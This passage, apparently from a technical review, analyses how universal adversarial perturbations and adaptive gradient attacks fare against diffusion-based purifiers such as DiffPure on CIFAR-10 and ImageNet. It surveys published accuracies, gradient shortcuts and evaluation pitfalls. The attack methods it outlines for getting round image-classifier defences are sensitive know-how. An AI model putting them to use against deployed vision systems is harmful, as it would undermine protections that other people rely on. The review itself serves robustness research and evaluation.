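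Comparing different patterns on the same classifier helps a little because they share a baseline, so any difference in the fooling ratio must come from the patterns or from chance. The three patterns differed by up to 25 points on a single classifier behind JPEG, but by at most 4 points behind DiffPure. DiffPure therefore removes nearly all of the advantage that one pattern has over another, which would happen whether it removed the patterns completely or weakened all three to about the same level.

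The small differences that remain may be due to chance. A difference of two points would be real if Zhang and colleagues had used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, as in their main tests. But Nguyen and colleagues measured about 4.1 seconds per photograph for DiffPure on an H100 GPU, so fifteen runs over the full set would take one GPU about 36 days. A smaller sample therefore seems more likely. With 1,000 photographs, chance alone would give the ratios a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is close to the spread of the fifteen values. The results would then be consistent with a single true ratio of about 38% for every pattern and every classifier.

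That would be odd, however, because AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-152, and behind NRP its fooling ratios were above 61%, compared with at most 38.6% for ResNet-152. One would expect damage from DiffPure to affect AlexNet more as well. Surviving patterns should also affect the two networks differently, as they do behind JPEG, so neither explanation accounts well for such similar ratios across classifiers. The purifier's own damage is probably a large part of the 38%, but these figures are not enough to determine how large.

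Weng and colleagues obtained a clearer result with NRP. They computed six patterns on ResNet-50, each with a different loss and again at 10/255, and tested them all on the same network with the purifier in front of it. The table shows four.

| Loss used to compute the pattern | Fooling ratio, no purifier | Fooling ratio behind NRP |
|---|---|---|
| Strong responses in every layer (from Fast Feature Fool) | 78.5% | 46.5% |
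| Margin loss | 87.3% | 27.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 94.8% | 23.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 91.8% | 17.9% |

The lowest of the six ratios with NRP was 17.7%. All six patterns have the same baseline, so it can't explain a gap of almost 29 points between patterns, and at least one pattern must have partly survived purification. The pattern that was weakest without a purifier did best with NRP. A pattern's strength against an undefended network is evidently a poor guide to how well it survives purification.

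The two NRP tests also gave different results. SPGD maximises the cross-entropy loss too, but with NRP in place its pattern changed 35.8% of ResNet-152's labels, about twice the 17.9% that Weng and colleagues measured on ResNet-50. The networks differ, and the two groups may have used different versions or settings of NRP, so a fooling ratio from one paper is a bad baseline for another.

### A targeted pattern behind DiffPure

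Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder, their targeted UAP computed on CLIP. They measured both clean and attacked images with and without each defence, which makes their results much easier to interpret. Their perturbation is much stronger than the ones above. The default budget is 32/255, and they mention no other budget in their defence tests.

The table shows the results for DiffPure, in per cent. The attacker's label is "ship" for CIFAR-10 and "hen" for ImageNet. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the two published figures. It is approximate, since pictures that really show ships or hens may count towards one figure and not the other.

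| Images | Correct label | Attacker's label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.9 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, clean, purified | 87.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, with pattern | 1.1 | 98.5 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, with pattern, purified | 40.2 | 48.8 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, clean | 71.1 | 0.2 | 28.7 |
| ImageNet, clean, purified | 64.8 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet, with pattern | 5.8 | 79.1 | 15.1 |
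| ImageNet, with pattern, purified | 27.4 | 18.7 | 53.9 |

Purified clean photographs almost never receive the label "hen", so the 18.7% must come from what remains of the pattern, not from the purifier's own damage. On CIFAR-10, 1.7% of purified clean images are labelled "ship", and the pattern raises that to 48.8%. DiffPure therefore fails to remove a good part of this pattern, although Xu and colleagues didn't design the pattern to survive purification. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) likewise reports that a UAP against image-editing models stays effective after diffusion purification.

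DiffPure weakened the pattern considerably. Without a defence, UnivIntruder patterns made at half the budget, 16/255, reached average targeted success rates of 71.1% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet, both higher than the full-strength pattern's rates after purification. So DiffPure seems to have reduced the attack more than halving the budget would have, though the comparison is rough because the averages cover other networks.

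### Removing the attacker's label without restoring the right one

DiffPure did not remove the pattern completely. After purification, accuracy was 47.3 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones for CIFAR-10 (40.2% versus 87.5%) and 37.4 points lower for ImageNet (27.4% versus 64.8%).

On CIFAR-10, images labelled "ship" account for nearly all of this shortfall. The share with another wrong label is 11.0%, almost the same as for purified clean images. With so few classes, images still affected by the pattern were apparently mostly labelled "ship", so the targeted success rate is a fair measure of the remaining harm.

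On ImageNet, purification removed the label "hen" from about 60 in 100 perturbed photographs, but accuracy rose by only about 22 points. After purification, 18.7 more in 100 perturbed photographs than clean ones were labelled "hen", and 18.7 more in 100 received some other wrong label. The targeted success rate counts only the "hen" labels, so it includes only half of the errors that the perturbation still causes.

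Many of those other labels may be for birds similar to hens. ImageNet has separate classes for cocks, partridges and other birds, and Xu and colleagues note that such similar labels lower the targeted success rate. Without a defence, "hen" was the top label for 67.14% of photographs on average, but among the top five for 95.43%. A weakened hen pattern might well lead the classifier to choose "partridge" instead. This is only a plausible guess, because Xu and colleagues don't list the labels that photographs received after purification.

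They also tested two other defences that act when an image comes in, without retraining the classifier. IG-Defense ranks the network's neurons by importance and alters the activations of the critical ones. TPAP changes the image, using the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, to add a perturbation meant to cancel the attacker's. Each cell shows the percentage without the defence and then with it.

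| Images and defence | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct | Attacked images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IG-Defense | 93.0 → 85.5 | 1.2 → 60.2 | 97.9 → 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TPAP | 93.0 → 79.5 | 1.2 → 23.2 | 97.9 → 49.0 |
| ImageNet, IG-Defense | 76.2 → 52.3 | 5.1 → 31.3 | 83.4 → 11.2 |
| ImageNet, TPAP | 69.8 → 32.4 | 7.5 → 5.2 | 70.6 → 0.6 |

On ImageNet, TPAP reduced targeted success to 0.6%, the best result of any defence here, but accuracy on the attacked photographs fell from 7.5% with no defence to 5.2%. Choosing a defence by targeted success alone would therefore mean choosing the only one that lowered accuracy.

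IG-Defense restored more correct labels than DiffPure on both image collections. But on clean ImageNet photographs it cost 23.9 points of accuracy, against 6.3 for DiffPure. At these rates, IG-Defense would produce more correct answers overall only if over three quarters of all incoming photographs carried the pattern. (The classifiers differ, so this is a rough estimate. The figures without a defence match those that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for ResNet-50 in the case of IG-Defense and for ResNet-18 in the case of TPAP.)

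### The same pattern against adversarially trained networks

Xu and colleagues also applied their CIFAR-10 pattern to thirteen adversarially trained networks, some of which also used a special architecture or were combined with other networks. All thirteen had been trained to resist image-specific attacks of 8/255, a quarter of the pattern's default budget. The table compares DiffPure with several of these networks, including those with the highest and lowest robust accuracy.

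| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct | Attacked images labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 87.5% | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| HYDRA | 89.0% | 63.5% | 16.0% |
| Self-adaptive training | 83.5% | 63.0% | 14.9% |
| Improved Kullback–Leibler training | 92.2% | 62.2% | 23.1% |
| MixedNUTS (several networks) | 95.2% | 59.2% | 30.4% |
| Robust overfitting study | 88.7% | 55.7% | 25.9% |

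The thirteen defences had robust accuracies from 55.7% to 63.5%, so even the worst did much better than DiffPure. Eleven also had higher accuracy than DiffPure on clean images. Targeted success ranged from 14.7% to 30.4%, and ranking the defences by it again gave a different order from ranking them by robust accuracy. For example, MixedNUTS labelled more attacked images correctly than the network from the robust overfitting study did, but it also labelled more of them "ship".

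None of the thirteen networks came close to its clean accuracy. HYDRA, the best of them, lost 25.5 percentage points under the perturbation. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, ten adversarially trained networks classified 28.8% to 44.2% of the attacked images correctly and labelled 16.2% to 44.7% as "bicycle", the attacker's target. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues tested eight such networks and found targeted success rates of 5.9% to 12.2%, lower than the 18.7% measured with DiffPure. They don't report the networks' accuracy on those attacked images, and the TPAP result shows that it can't be inferred from a low rate of "hen" labels.

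### JPEG, blurring and rounding

Simple filters can appear effective in tests with image-specific perturbations. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* took images attacked with AutoAttack and converted their pixel values back to whole numbers between 0 and 255, as saving an ordinary image file does. This alone restored accuracy to 38.25%. A filter that slightly smooths each colour channel raised it to 55.85%. The paper attributes these gains to adversarial images lying close to a decision boundary.

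As with the resizing test on AlexNet, there is little reason to expect the same for UAPs. Rounding changes a pixel value by at most half a unit, which has little effect on a pattern that changes it by up to 10 units. According to the paper, early JPEG defences were effective only against small perturbations. Zhang and colleagues' test is consistent with this, with fooling ratios of 68% to 80% despite the JPEG defence.

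A detection test by Xu and colleagues also suggests that UAPs can be insensitive to mild filtering. They altered clean and attacked images in six ways, including JPEG compression at quality 50 and Gaussian blur, and measured how far each alteration moved an image's CLIP vector. A fragile attack should make the vector move unusually far, but the scores for clean and attacked images overlapped so much that the method could hardly tell them apart. The pattern was stable under JPEG and blur even though Xu and colleagues had not trained it to survive them. However, the test doesn't measure how many labels the pattern would still change after filtering.

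### The missing tests at other noise levels

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report results for UAPs against DiffPure at more than one noise level $t^*$. A higher $t^*$ should weaken the pattern but also raise the baseline label-change rate, so the fooling ratio might fall at first and then rise again. A single ratio of 38% could therefore result from too little noise or too much.

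Nguyen and colleagues show that, with the type of diffusion model DiffPure uses, fine details in a photograph of a panda, such as a bamboo stick, began to disappear when the noise reached a standard deviation of 4. At 16, the panda itself was no longer recognisable. If these figures refer to pixel values between −1 and 1, the usual ImageNet setting of $t^*=0.15$ corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.52, so it might seem that DiffPure could add much more noise before losing such details.

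However, classifiers lose accuracy at much lower noise levels than that. In the smoothing experiments by Carlini and colleagues, which used a single denoising step, clean accuracy on ImageNet had already fallen to 60.0% at a standard deviation of 2 on the same scale. The figure for DiffPure could differ, but a defender can't choose $t^*$ by checking whether the purified picture looks right to a person.

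A more useful experiment would purify a clean and an attacked copy of each photograph at several values of $t^*$, using the same random noise for both copies. Any difference between the two labels would then come from the perturbation. Comparing the labels of the purified clean copy and the original photograph would show how often purification alone changes the label at each $t^*$, and comparing the purified attacked copy's label with the true label would show how often the purifier restored a correct answer.

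## Tests with attackers who know about the purifier

An attacker who knows that DiffPure purifies a classifier's inputs can search for a perturbation that still causes errors after purification. Nearly all published tests of this kind compute a separate perturbation for each image. Between 2022 and 2024, they lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to about 46% with the same limit on perturbation size. Accuracy fell because researchers found better ways to compute the gradients of DiffPure, which itself did not change.

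### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the same small steps within a budget as the average-loss method for UAPs, but for one image at a time. With a purifier in place, the loss depends on the purified image. If $P(x,\omega)$ is the purified version of image $x$ when the purifier draws the random noise $\omega$, the attacker tries to raise

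$$\mathbb E_\omega\,\mathcal L\big(f(P(x+v,\omega)),\,y\big).$$

To account for the purifier, attackers need to know how each pixel of the incoming image affects the final result. Kang, Song and Li (2023) explain in *DiffAttack* that calculating this gradient takes a lot of memory, because a computer normally keeps the intermediate results of every layer, and DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers a hundred times or more. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory.

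The gradient is also a product of one factor per step, which can make it unstable. Over 100 steps, shrinking by 5% at each step would leave 0.6% of it, while growing by 5% at each step would enlarge it about 130-fold. The purifier draws new noise on each run, so a change that helps the attacker in one run may not help in the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages out much of the noise that changes between runs, reducing the random error by a factor of about 4.5 with 20 runs. Averaging does not remove errors that are the same in every run, which the shortcuts that save memory can introduce.

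Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the crudest of these shortcuts. The attacker runs the real purifier to get the purified image, but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This approximation is poor for a denoiser, which weakened fine stripes much more than broad ones in the Gaussian calculation. The attacker may therefore use much of the allowed perturbation on fine detail that the purifier then removes.

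Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately the computer solves the equation. Lee and Kim instead calculated exact gradients for a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Kang and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which saves the image after each step of the full process and recomputes the other intermediate values one segment at a time while working backwards. This takes more computing time but gives the gradient of the purifier that the defender actually runs.

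The choice of gradient can matter more than the choice of attack. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. The top-left number is from Nie and colleagues, and the others are from Lee and Kim.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Accuracy under BPDA was 81.45%. PGD was slightly weaker than AutoAttack when both used the adjoint method, and much stronger with better gradients.

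Small programming errors can also weaken an attack. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that a common software library rounds the time steps. Unless the attacker's code accounts for this, it calculates gradients at slightly different noise levels from those the purifier used.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that attacks with accurate gradients work mainly on the diffusion model, not the classifier. A denoiser is supposed to return every input to the range of ordinary images, but it is a neural network whose output can be steered by changing the input. According to their theorem, following the exact gradient raises the probability of a wrong label, averaged over the possible denoising paths. They describe this as changing the denoiser's parameters, although its weights stay fixed and only its output changes. The theorem doesn't quantify how much an attacker can raise that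 probability with a perturbation of limited size, so experiments are still needed.

### DiffPure's accuracy since 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images from each dataset. Its robust accuracy was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and, with ResNet-50, 40.93% on ImageNet at 4/255. The attacks were adaptive and used gradients through the whole purifier, at a time when most evaluations of purifiers relied on BPDA.

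Lee and Kim's surrogate process reduced the CIFAR-10 figure by almost 24 points, to 46.84%, but reduced the ImageNet figure only from 40.93% to 38.71%. With 512 images, such figures have a standard error of about 2 points. Lee and Kim also used only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet result may still be too favourable to the defence.

Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with a new loss that pushes the partly denoised image away from the image that had the same noise level when the purifier was adding noise. They report that this lowered robust accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet relative to earlier attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used checkpointing to obtain exact gradients and found that DiffPure did worse than first claimed.

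In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) then tested whether a longer attack would lower DiffPure's accuracy further. With 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT runs, accuracy was 45.83%. Doubling the EOT runs gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so this attack seems to have reached its limit.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for WideResNets with 28 and 70 layers. A dash means the comparison has no matching figure.

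| Test | Images | Purifications that decide the result | 28 layers | 70 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 512 | One | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 512 | One | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 512 | One | – | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | 256 | Majority of ten | – | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | 256 | Worst of ten | – | 17.19% |

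Kassis and colleagues also ran a test in which each result depended on a single purification. With only ten attack steps, they reduced accuracy to 48.05%, compared with the 62.11% an earlier group had reported. Several groups using different code have therefore measured DiffPure's accuracy after one purification at roughly 46% to 51%.

Randomness also appeared to help less when attackers had better gradients. Nie and colleagues found an accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure and 39.86% for a version that adds no fresh noise during denoising. They suggested that the missing randomness made the second version easier to attack. In a similar comparison with better gradients, Li and colleagues found accuracies of 45.83% and 41.21%. Most of the 31-point advantage in the first comparison therefore seems to have come from the difficulty of calculating gradients through a noisy process.

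On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, DiffPure was much less effective against attackers who knew about it. When Li and colleagues attacked the classifier without using the purifier, the classifier with DiffPure still labeled 91.49% of the attacked images correctly. Accuracy was 34.30% when Lee and Kim attacked through the purifier. Both tests used a 28-layer WideResNet and a budget of 8/255, but their purifier settings differed.

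### One purification or the worst of ten

The last two rows of the table come from the same attack but measure different things. DiffPure normally purifies an image once and classifies the result. In the worst-of-ten test, an image counts as correctly classified only if all ten purified copies get the right label. DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, used this measure to represent an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, for example at a login that allows a limited number of attempts.

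Suppose each purification of an image has a 10% chance of producing a wrong label, independently of the others. Accuracy after one purification is then 90%. Only 35% of images get the right label in all ten purifications (the worst-case accuracy), but a majority vote over the ten is right for almost every image. If instead 10% of images are mislabeled every time and the rest never are, all three accuracies are 90%. A large gap between worst-case and majority-vote accuracy therefore means that many images fail only on some draws of the noise.

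The gap between worst-case and majority-vote accuracy is especially large for BPDA. In tests by Kassis and colleagues, BPDA reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 32.81% in the worst case but only to 72.27% by majority vote. With exact gradients, the figures were 17.19% and 39.45%. An attack with poor gradients can therefore look strong if one failure in ten counts as a successful attack.

The worst-case figure may also include errors that the perturbation did not cause. Kassis and colleagues purify ten copies at every attack step and stop as soon as the attack succeeds, so an image may have to be classified correctly after up to 1,000 purifications over 100 steps. If purification caused a clean image to be misclassified once in 1,000 runs on average, that image would have a 63% chance of being misclassified at least once in 1,000 runs. A fair control would purify clean images the same number of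 times.

With exact gradients, the special features of earlier attacks made little difference. DiffHammer is meant to ignore gradients from runs classed as hard to attack. Its own code lowered DiffPure's worst-case accuracy to 22.66%, and a reimplementation by Kassis and colleagues with their gradients lowered it to 10.16%. Under majority vote, however, the reimplementation's result differed from the standard attack's by only three images out of 256. The loss from DiffAttack gave the same majority-vote result as the standard attack on CIFAR-10 and did 9.4 points worse on ImageNet.

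On ImageNet at 4/255, the standard attack with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's worst-of-eight accuracy to 12.11% with a WideResNet and 21.09% with DeiT-S, a vision transformer. With majority voting, accuracy was 29.69% and 32.81%, respectively. These results are well below the 40.93% from 2022, although the classifiers and the voting differ.

Kassis and colleagues recommend majority voting as a better way to use a purifier. The vote protects against an attacker who resubmits an image until the random noise happens to let the attack succeed, but its benefit against a well-computed perturbation is less clear. Lee and Kim found that combining up to 40 purifications raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same. The 39.45% obtained by majority vote is also no higher than the results after one purification.

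For a UAP, accuracy after one purification is usually the relevant measure. An attacker who adds the pattern to thousands of photographs cares what share of them are mislabeled, and the system purifies each photograph once. Kassis and colleagues call a test with one purification per image statistically invalid. Such a test is unreliable for any single image, but averaged over enough images it gives an unbiased estimate of this share.

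### Improved purifiers under the stronger tests

Some attempts to improve DiffPure made it easier to attack. GDMP, a purifier from 2022, steers the denoising so that the result stays close to the incoming image, which evidently also preserves much of any attack on that image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.59% under BPDA, but only 24.06% under Lee and Kim's PGD attack. Without the steering, its accuracy under the PGD attack was 38.44%. A version that steered by structural similarity had the highest clean accuracy, at 93.75%, and the lowest robust accuracy, at 6.88%.

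MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to steer the denoising. The MimicDiffusion paper reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. An attacker must differentiate the steering signal, which is itself a gradient, and standard software disables this by default. After restoring the missing gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to 2.73% in the worst case and 25.78% by majority vote, using 128 purified copies.

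Lee and Kim's own purifier processes each image eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. It reached 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, nine points above DiffPure. *Keep It Real* objects that Lee and Kim tested the new defence only with the attack that had broken the old one, not with one designed for it. The purifier is also slow. Nguyen and colleagues measured about 47 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an H100 GPU.

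Li and colleagues changed the denoiser's training instead. Their method, ADBM, adds adversarial perturbations to the noisy training images, and the diffusion model learns to remove them together with the Gaussian noise. This raised accuracy from 42.2% to 47.7% in a comparison that used five denoising steps without fresh noise. They proved that a single denoising step would remove the perturbation completely if the training loss reached zero, which no real network achieves. ADBM needs a classifier to compute the training perturbations, so it is no longer an off-the-shelf denoiser. Li and colleagues report that a model trained with one classifier protected two others comparably well.

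NADD, the method by Nguyen and colleagues, adds much more noise than DiffPure, then pulls the image back during denoising toward a random point at a set distance from the input. This distance is small enough to preserve the scene but large enough to keep the perturbation from returning. Because NADD needs fewer than 38 steps, an attacker can calculate its full gradient directly. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, about two points above the previous best, which appears to be Lee and Kim's 42.15% under PGD. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, so the two figures may not be comparable.

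| Purifier | Test | Robust accuracy | DiffPure in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD | 55.82% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | ImageNet, 4/255, PGD | 42.15% | 38.71% |
| ADBM | CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD | 47.7% | 42.2% |
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255, AutoAttack | 44.23% | – |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD | 24.06% | 46.84% |

Attack settings still vary from paper to paper. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) tested its purifier, DiffAP, with 5 EOT runs, while Lee and Kim used 20.

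Nie and colleagues had also suggested placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and in their tests this raised robust accuracy. Lee and Kim found that it lowered robust accuracy. One such classifier had an accuracy of 69.03% on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier at $t^*=0.1$, and 52.97% at $t^*=0.2$.

### What image-specific results imply for UAPs

The rule that the best UAP does no more damage than the best image-specific attack at the same budget also holds behind a randomised purifier. Let $a_i(v)$ be the probability that image $i$ gets the right label after purification when it carries perturbation $v$. Then, for $n$ images,

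$$\min_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i(v)\ \ \ge\ \ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|v_i\|\le\epsilon} a_i(v_i).$$

Accuracy under the best possible UAP is at least as high as accuracy under the best possible image-specific attack with the same budget. This holds even when the attacker knows everything about the purifier except the noise.

A UAP at 8/255 might still push DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 46%, because that figure comes only from the best attack that Li and colleagues found. If the true worst-case accuracy were 30%, for example, a UAP that left 35% would be possible. The 2022 result of 70% has already proved too high to serve as a minimum. Longer attacks brought Li and colleagues no further gain, which shows that their method had converged, but a different method might lower the accuracy further.

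A further problem is that the budgets differ, particularly on ImageNet, where tests of purifiers use 4/255 and most UAPs use 10/255 or more. *Keep It Real* tested purifiers that compress an image and reconstruct it with realistic detail. With the best of these, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.0% at 4/255 to 21.1% at 8/255 and 6.4% at 16/255. These purifiers are not diffusion models, so the figures only suggest what might happen to DiffPure. Still, an accuracy floor measured at 4/255 does not carry over to 10/255.

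The low accuracies under image-specific attacks could also lead readers to overestimate the damage a UAP can do. A perturbation computed for one photograph can exploit details in it that are ambiguous to the denoiser, and other photographs have different ambiguities. Even the best UAP may therefore leave accuracy much higher than image-specific attacks do.

Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with smooth, low-frequency changes, a type of perturbation that makes the result relevant to UAPs. They reasoned that the purifier's noise easily hides abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Their method blurs the image by different amounts in different places and limits the change with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Even when a majority vote decided the label, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

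This fits the Gaussian calculation, and UAPs with large shapes might benefit from the same weakness. But Kassis and colleagues fitted the blurring to each image and didn't limit how much any one pixel value could change, so the floor argument can't be used here to draw conclusions about UAPs at 10/255.

### Optimising one pattern through the purifier

The direct test would be to compute a UAP with the purifier included in the calculation, but no published study appears to have done this for an image classifier behind a diffusion purifier. The closest result is from image editing, where *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* reports that its universal pattern was at least as effective after diffusion purification as perturbations computed for individual images. However, the reported test applied the purifier only to finished patterns, and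 the aim was to disrupt an editing model rather than to change a label.

The calculation itself would be a small extension of the average-loss method. The attacker would solve

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \mathbb E_\omega\,\mathcal L\big(f(P(x_i+v,\omega)),\,y_i\big),$$

drawing fresh purifier noise for every image in each batch.

The amount of computation required doesn't explain why nobody has published such a test. An attacker using Zhang and colleagues' settings for UAPs, 1,600 steps with 125 images each, would need 200,000 gradients through the purifier. Li and colleagues computed up to ten times as many for one evaluation on CIFAR-10, with 512 images, 200 steps and 20 EOT runs. Lee and Kim's ImageNet test, with 20 steps, needed about 205,000, though they shortened the purifier to make computing the gradients feasible.

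One might also expect the purifier's randomness to be less of an obstacle for a UAP, because averaging over many images averages out the noise as well. Suppose the attacker uses $B$ images per step and purifies each one $K$ times. For any one component of the gradient, let $\tau^2$ be the variance between images and $s^2$ the variance caused by the purifier's noise. The variance of the average is then

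$$\frac{\tau^2}{B}+\frac{s^2}{BK}.$$

For a fixed number of purifications $BK$, the best choice is $K=1$ with as many images as possible, so the attacker needs no separate EOT runs. With 125 images, the error caused by the purifier has a standard deviation 2.5 times smaller than in an image-specific attack with 20 runs.

This supports the argument only in part, because gradients from different images point in different directions and partly cancel, which shrinks the useful signal too. If the average gradient is less than two fifths as long as a typical single-image gradient, the purifier's noise is larger relative to the signal than in the image-specific attack. Nobody has measured this ratio behind a diffusion purifier. In undefended networks, images share boundary directions, which suggests that their gradients are far from cancelling completely, but denoising may change which directions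 they share.

Averaging over many images also doesn't correct a gradient that is wrong in the same way for every image. A UAP computed with BPDA would waste its perturbation budget on fine detail that DiffPure removes, however many images the attacker used. A fair test of DiffPure would need to compute the gradient with checkpointing or a good surrogate process, as in the image-specific case.

The purifier draws fresh noise for each new photograph, so a pattern that changes the label under half of all noise draws will change about half the labels, no matter how precisely the attacker computed it. Averaging over noise draws makes the best pattern easier to find, but how much damage that pattern does depends on how much of it can survive denoising across many different photographs.

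## Measurements of what purifiers do to an image

Comparing a purified image with the clean original, pixel by pixel, gives more direct evidence of what survives denoising than counting errors does. For a given draw $\omega$ of the purifier's noise, the difference has two parts:

$$P(x+v,\omega)-x=\big[P(x,\omega)-x\big]+\big[P(x+v,\omega)-P(x,\omega)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change the purifier makes to the clean image even without a perturbation. The second is what remains of the perturbation after purification. The measurements below all come from image-specific attacks or random noise, so they are only indirect evidence about UAPs.

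### Distance from the clean original

Liu and Wei attacked images, purified them with DiffPure's usual noise levels, and calculated each image's Euclidean distance from the clean original before and after purification. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Images | Distance before purification | Distance after purification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255 | 1.08 | 3.65 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise up to 8/255 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
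| CIFAR-10, random noise up to 32/255 | 4.02 | 3.82 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise up to 128/255 | 16.05 | 9.31 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 3.54 | 17.71 |

Purification left the attacked images three to five times farther from the originals than they were before it. The images also looked less like the originals. On CIFAR-10, their structural similarity to the originals, a standard measure where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. These results contradict the intuitive account that denoising pulls an attacked image back towards the clean one.

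However, harmless random noise of the same size gave almost the same result as the attack. The distance after purification therefore comes mostly from detail the purifier redrew (the first bracket), and is weak evidence of whether the perturbation is still there.

The increase also depends on how small the attacks were. A full-strength UAP at 10/255 has a length of about 17 on a 256-pixel photograph, which is nearly the distance between purified ImageNet photographs and their originals. Purification might therefore leave a photograph with a UAP at about the same distance from the original, whether or not it removed the pattern.

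### How the random draw hides the compression

To separate the two brackets, Liu and Wei controlled the purifier's random numbers. When they purified the same CIFAR-10 image repeatedly with fresh noise, the purifier's changes had an average correlation of 0.22 between runs. The correlation rose to 0.93 when they fixed the noise and purified slightly different versions of the image. Measured as variance, the noise thus had about 170 times as much influence on the purifier's changes as a small perturbation of the image did.

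With the noise fixed, the purified versions also lay much closer together than the versions that went in. Their average distance from their common centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. With fresh noise for each run, it grew to 3.28. Liu and Wei call the shrinkage compression of the image space, and they measure it with the compression rate:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|P(x+v,\omega)-P(x,\omega)\|}{\|v\|}.$$

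The rate is the length of the second bracket divided by the length of the original perturbation, so a rate of 0.23 means that 23% of the perturbation's length remains. In practice they estimated the rate with random noise, which needs no gradients.

They then compared the compression rate with robust accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker who knew the exact random numbers the purifier would use. The table covers DiffPure's usual random sampling, a version that denoises without first adding noise, and DDIM, a sampler that adds noise at the start but none while denoising. Each cell gives the compression rate, then the robust accuracy.

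| Noise level $t^*$ | Random sampling | Denoising only | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55, 0.1% | 0.46, 0.6% | 0.64, 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.30, 8.6% | 0.25, 18.5% | 0.36, 2.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.23, 23.7% | 0.20, 34.9% | 0.28, 10.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.20, 35.3% | 0.18, 43.0% | 0.24, 15.6% |

All three methods fall close to a single curve, which suggests that the amount of compression matters more than how a purifier achieves it. Halving a perturbation barely improves accuracy, and the benefit appears only when less than about a third of the perturbation remains.

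At a compression rate of 0.23, a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier with a strength of about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the undefended classifier tolerates on each purified clean image and used this to predict robust accuracy. For random sampling, they predicted 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For denoising only, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. One possible reason for the gap is that the purifier compresses adversarial perturbations less than it does random noise.

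The explanation is less well supported on ImageNet, where the compression rate was 0.147, which predicts a robust accuracy of 42.2%. Liu and Wei lacked the compute for a full-gradient attack, but BPDA, which is usually weak against diffusion purifiers, still lowered accuracy to 29.5% with the noise fixed. The two setups may have differed, since clean accuracy was 73.6% in one and 68.5% in the other.

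Compression can also differ between directions, which a single rate doesn't show. When Liu and Wei followed a random perturbation through the denoising steps, it shrank quickly at first and then hardly at all. This fits their view that denoising largely preserves changes from one natural image to another. A UAP containing much of that kind of change would keep far more than 15% or 23% of its length.

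### Robustness with the randomness held fixed

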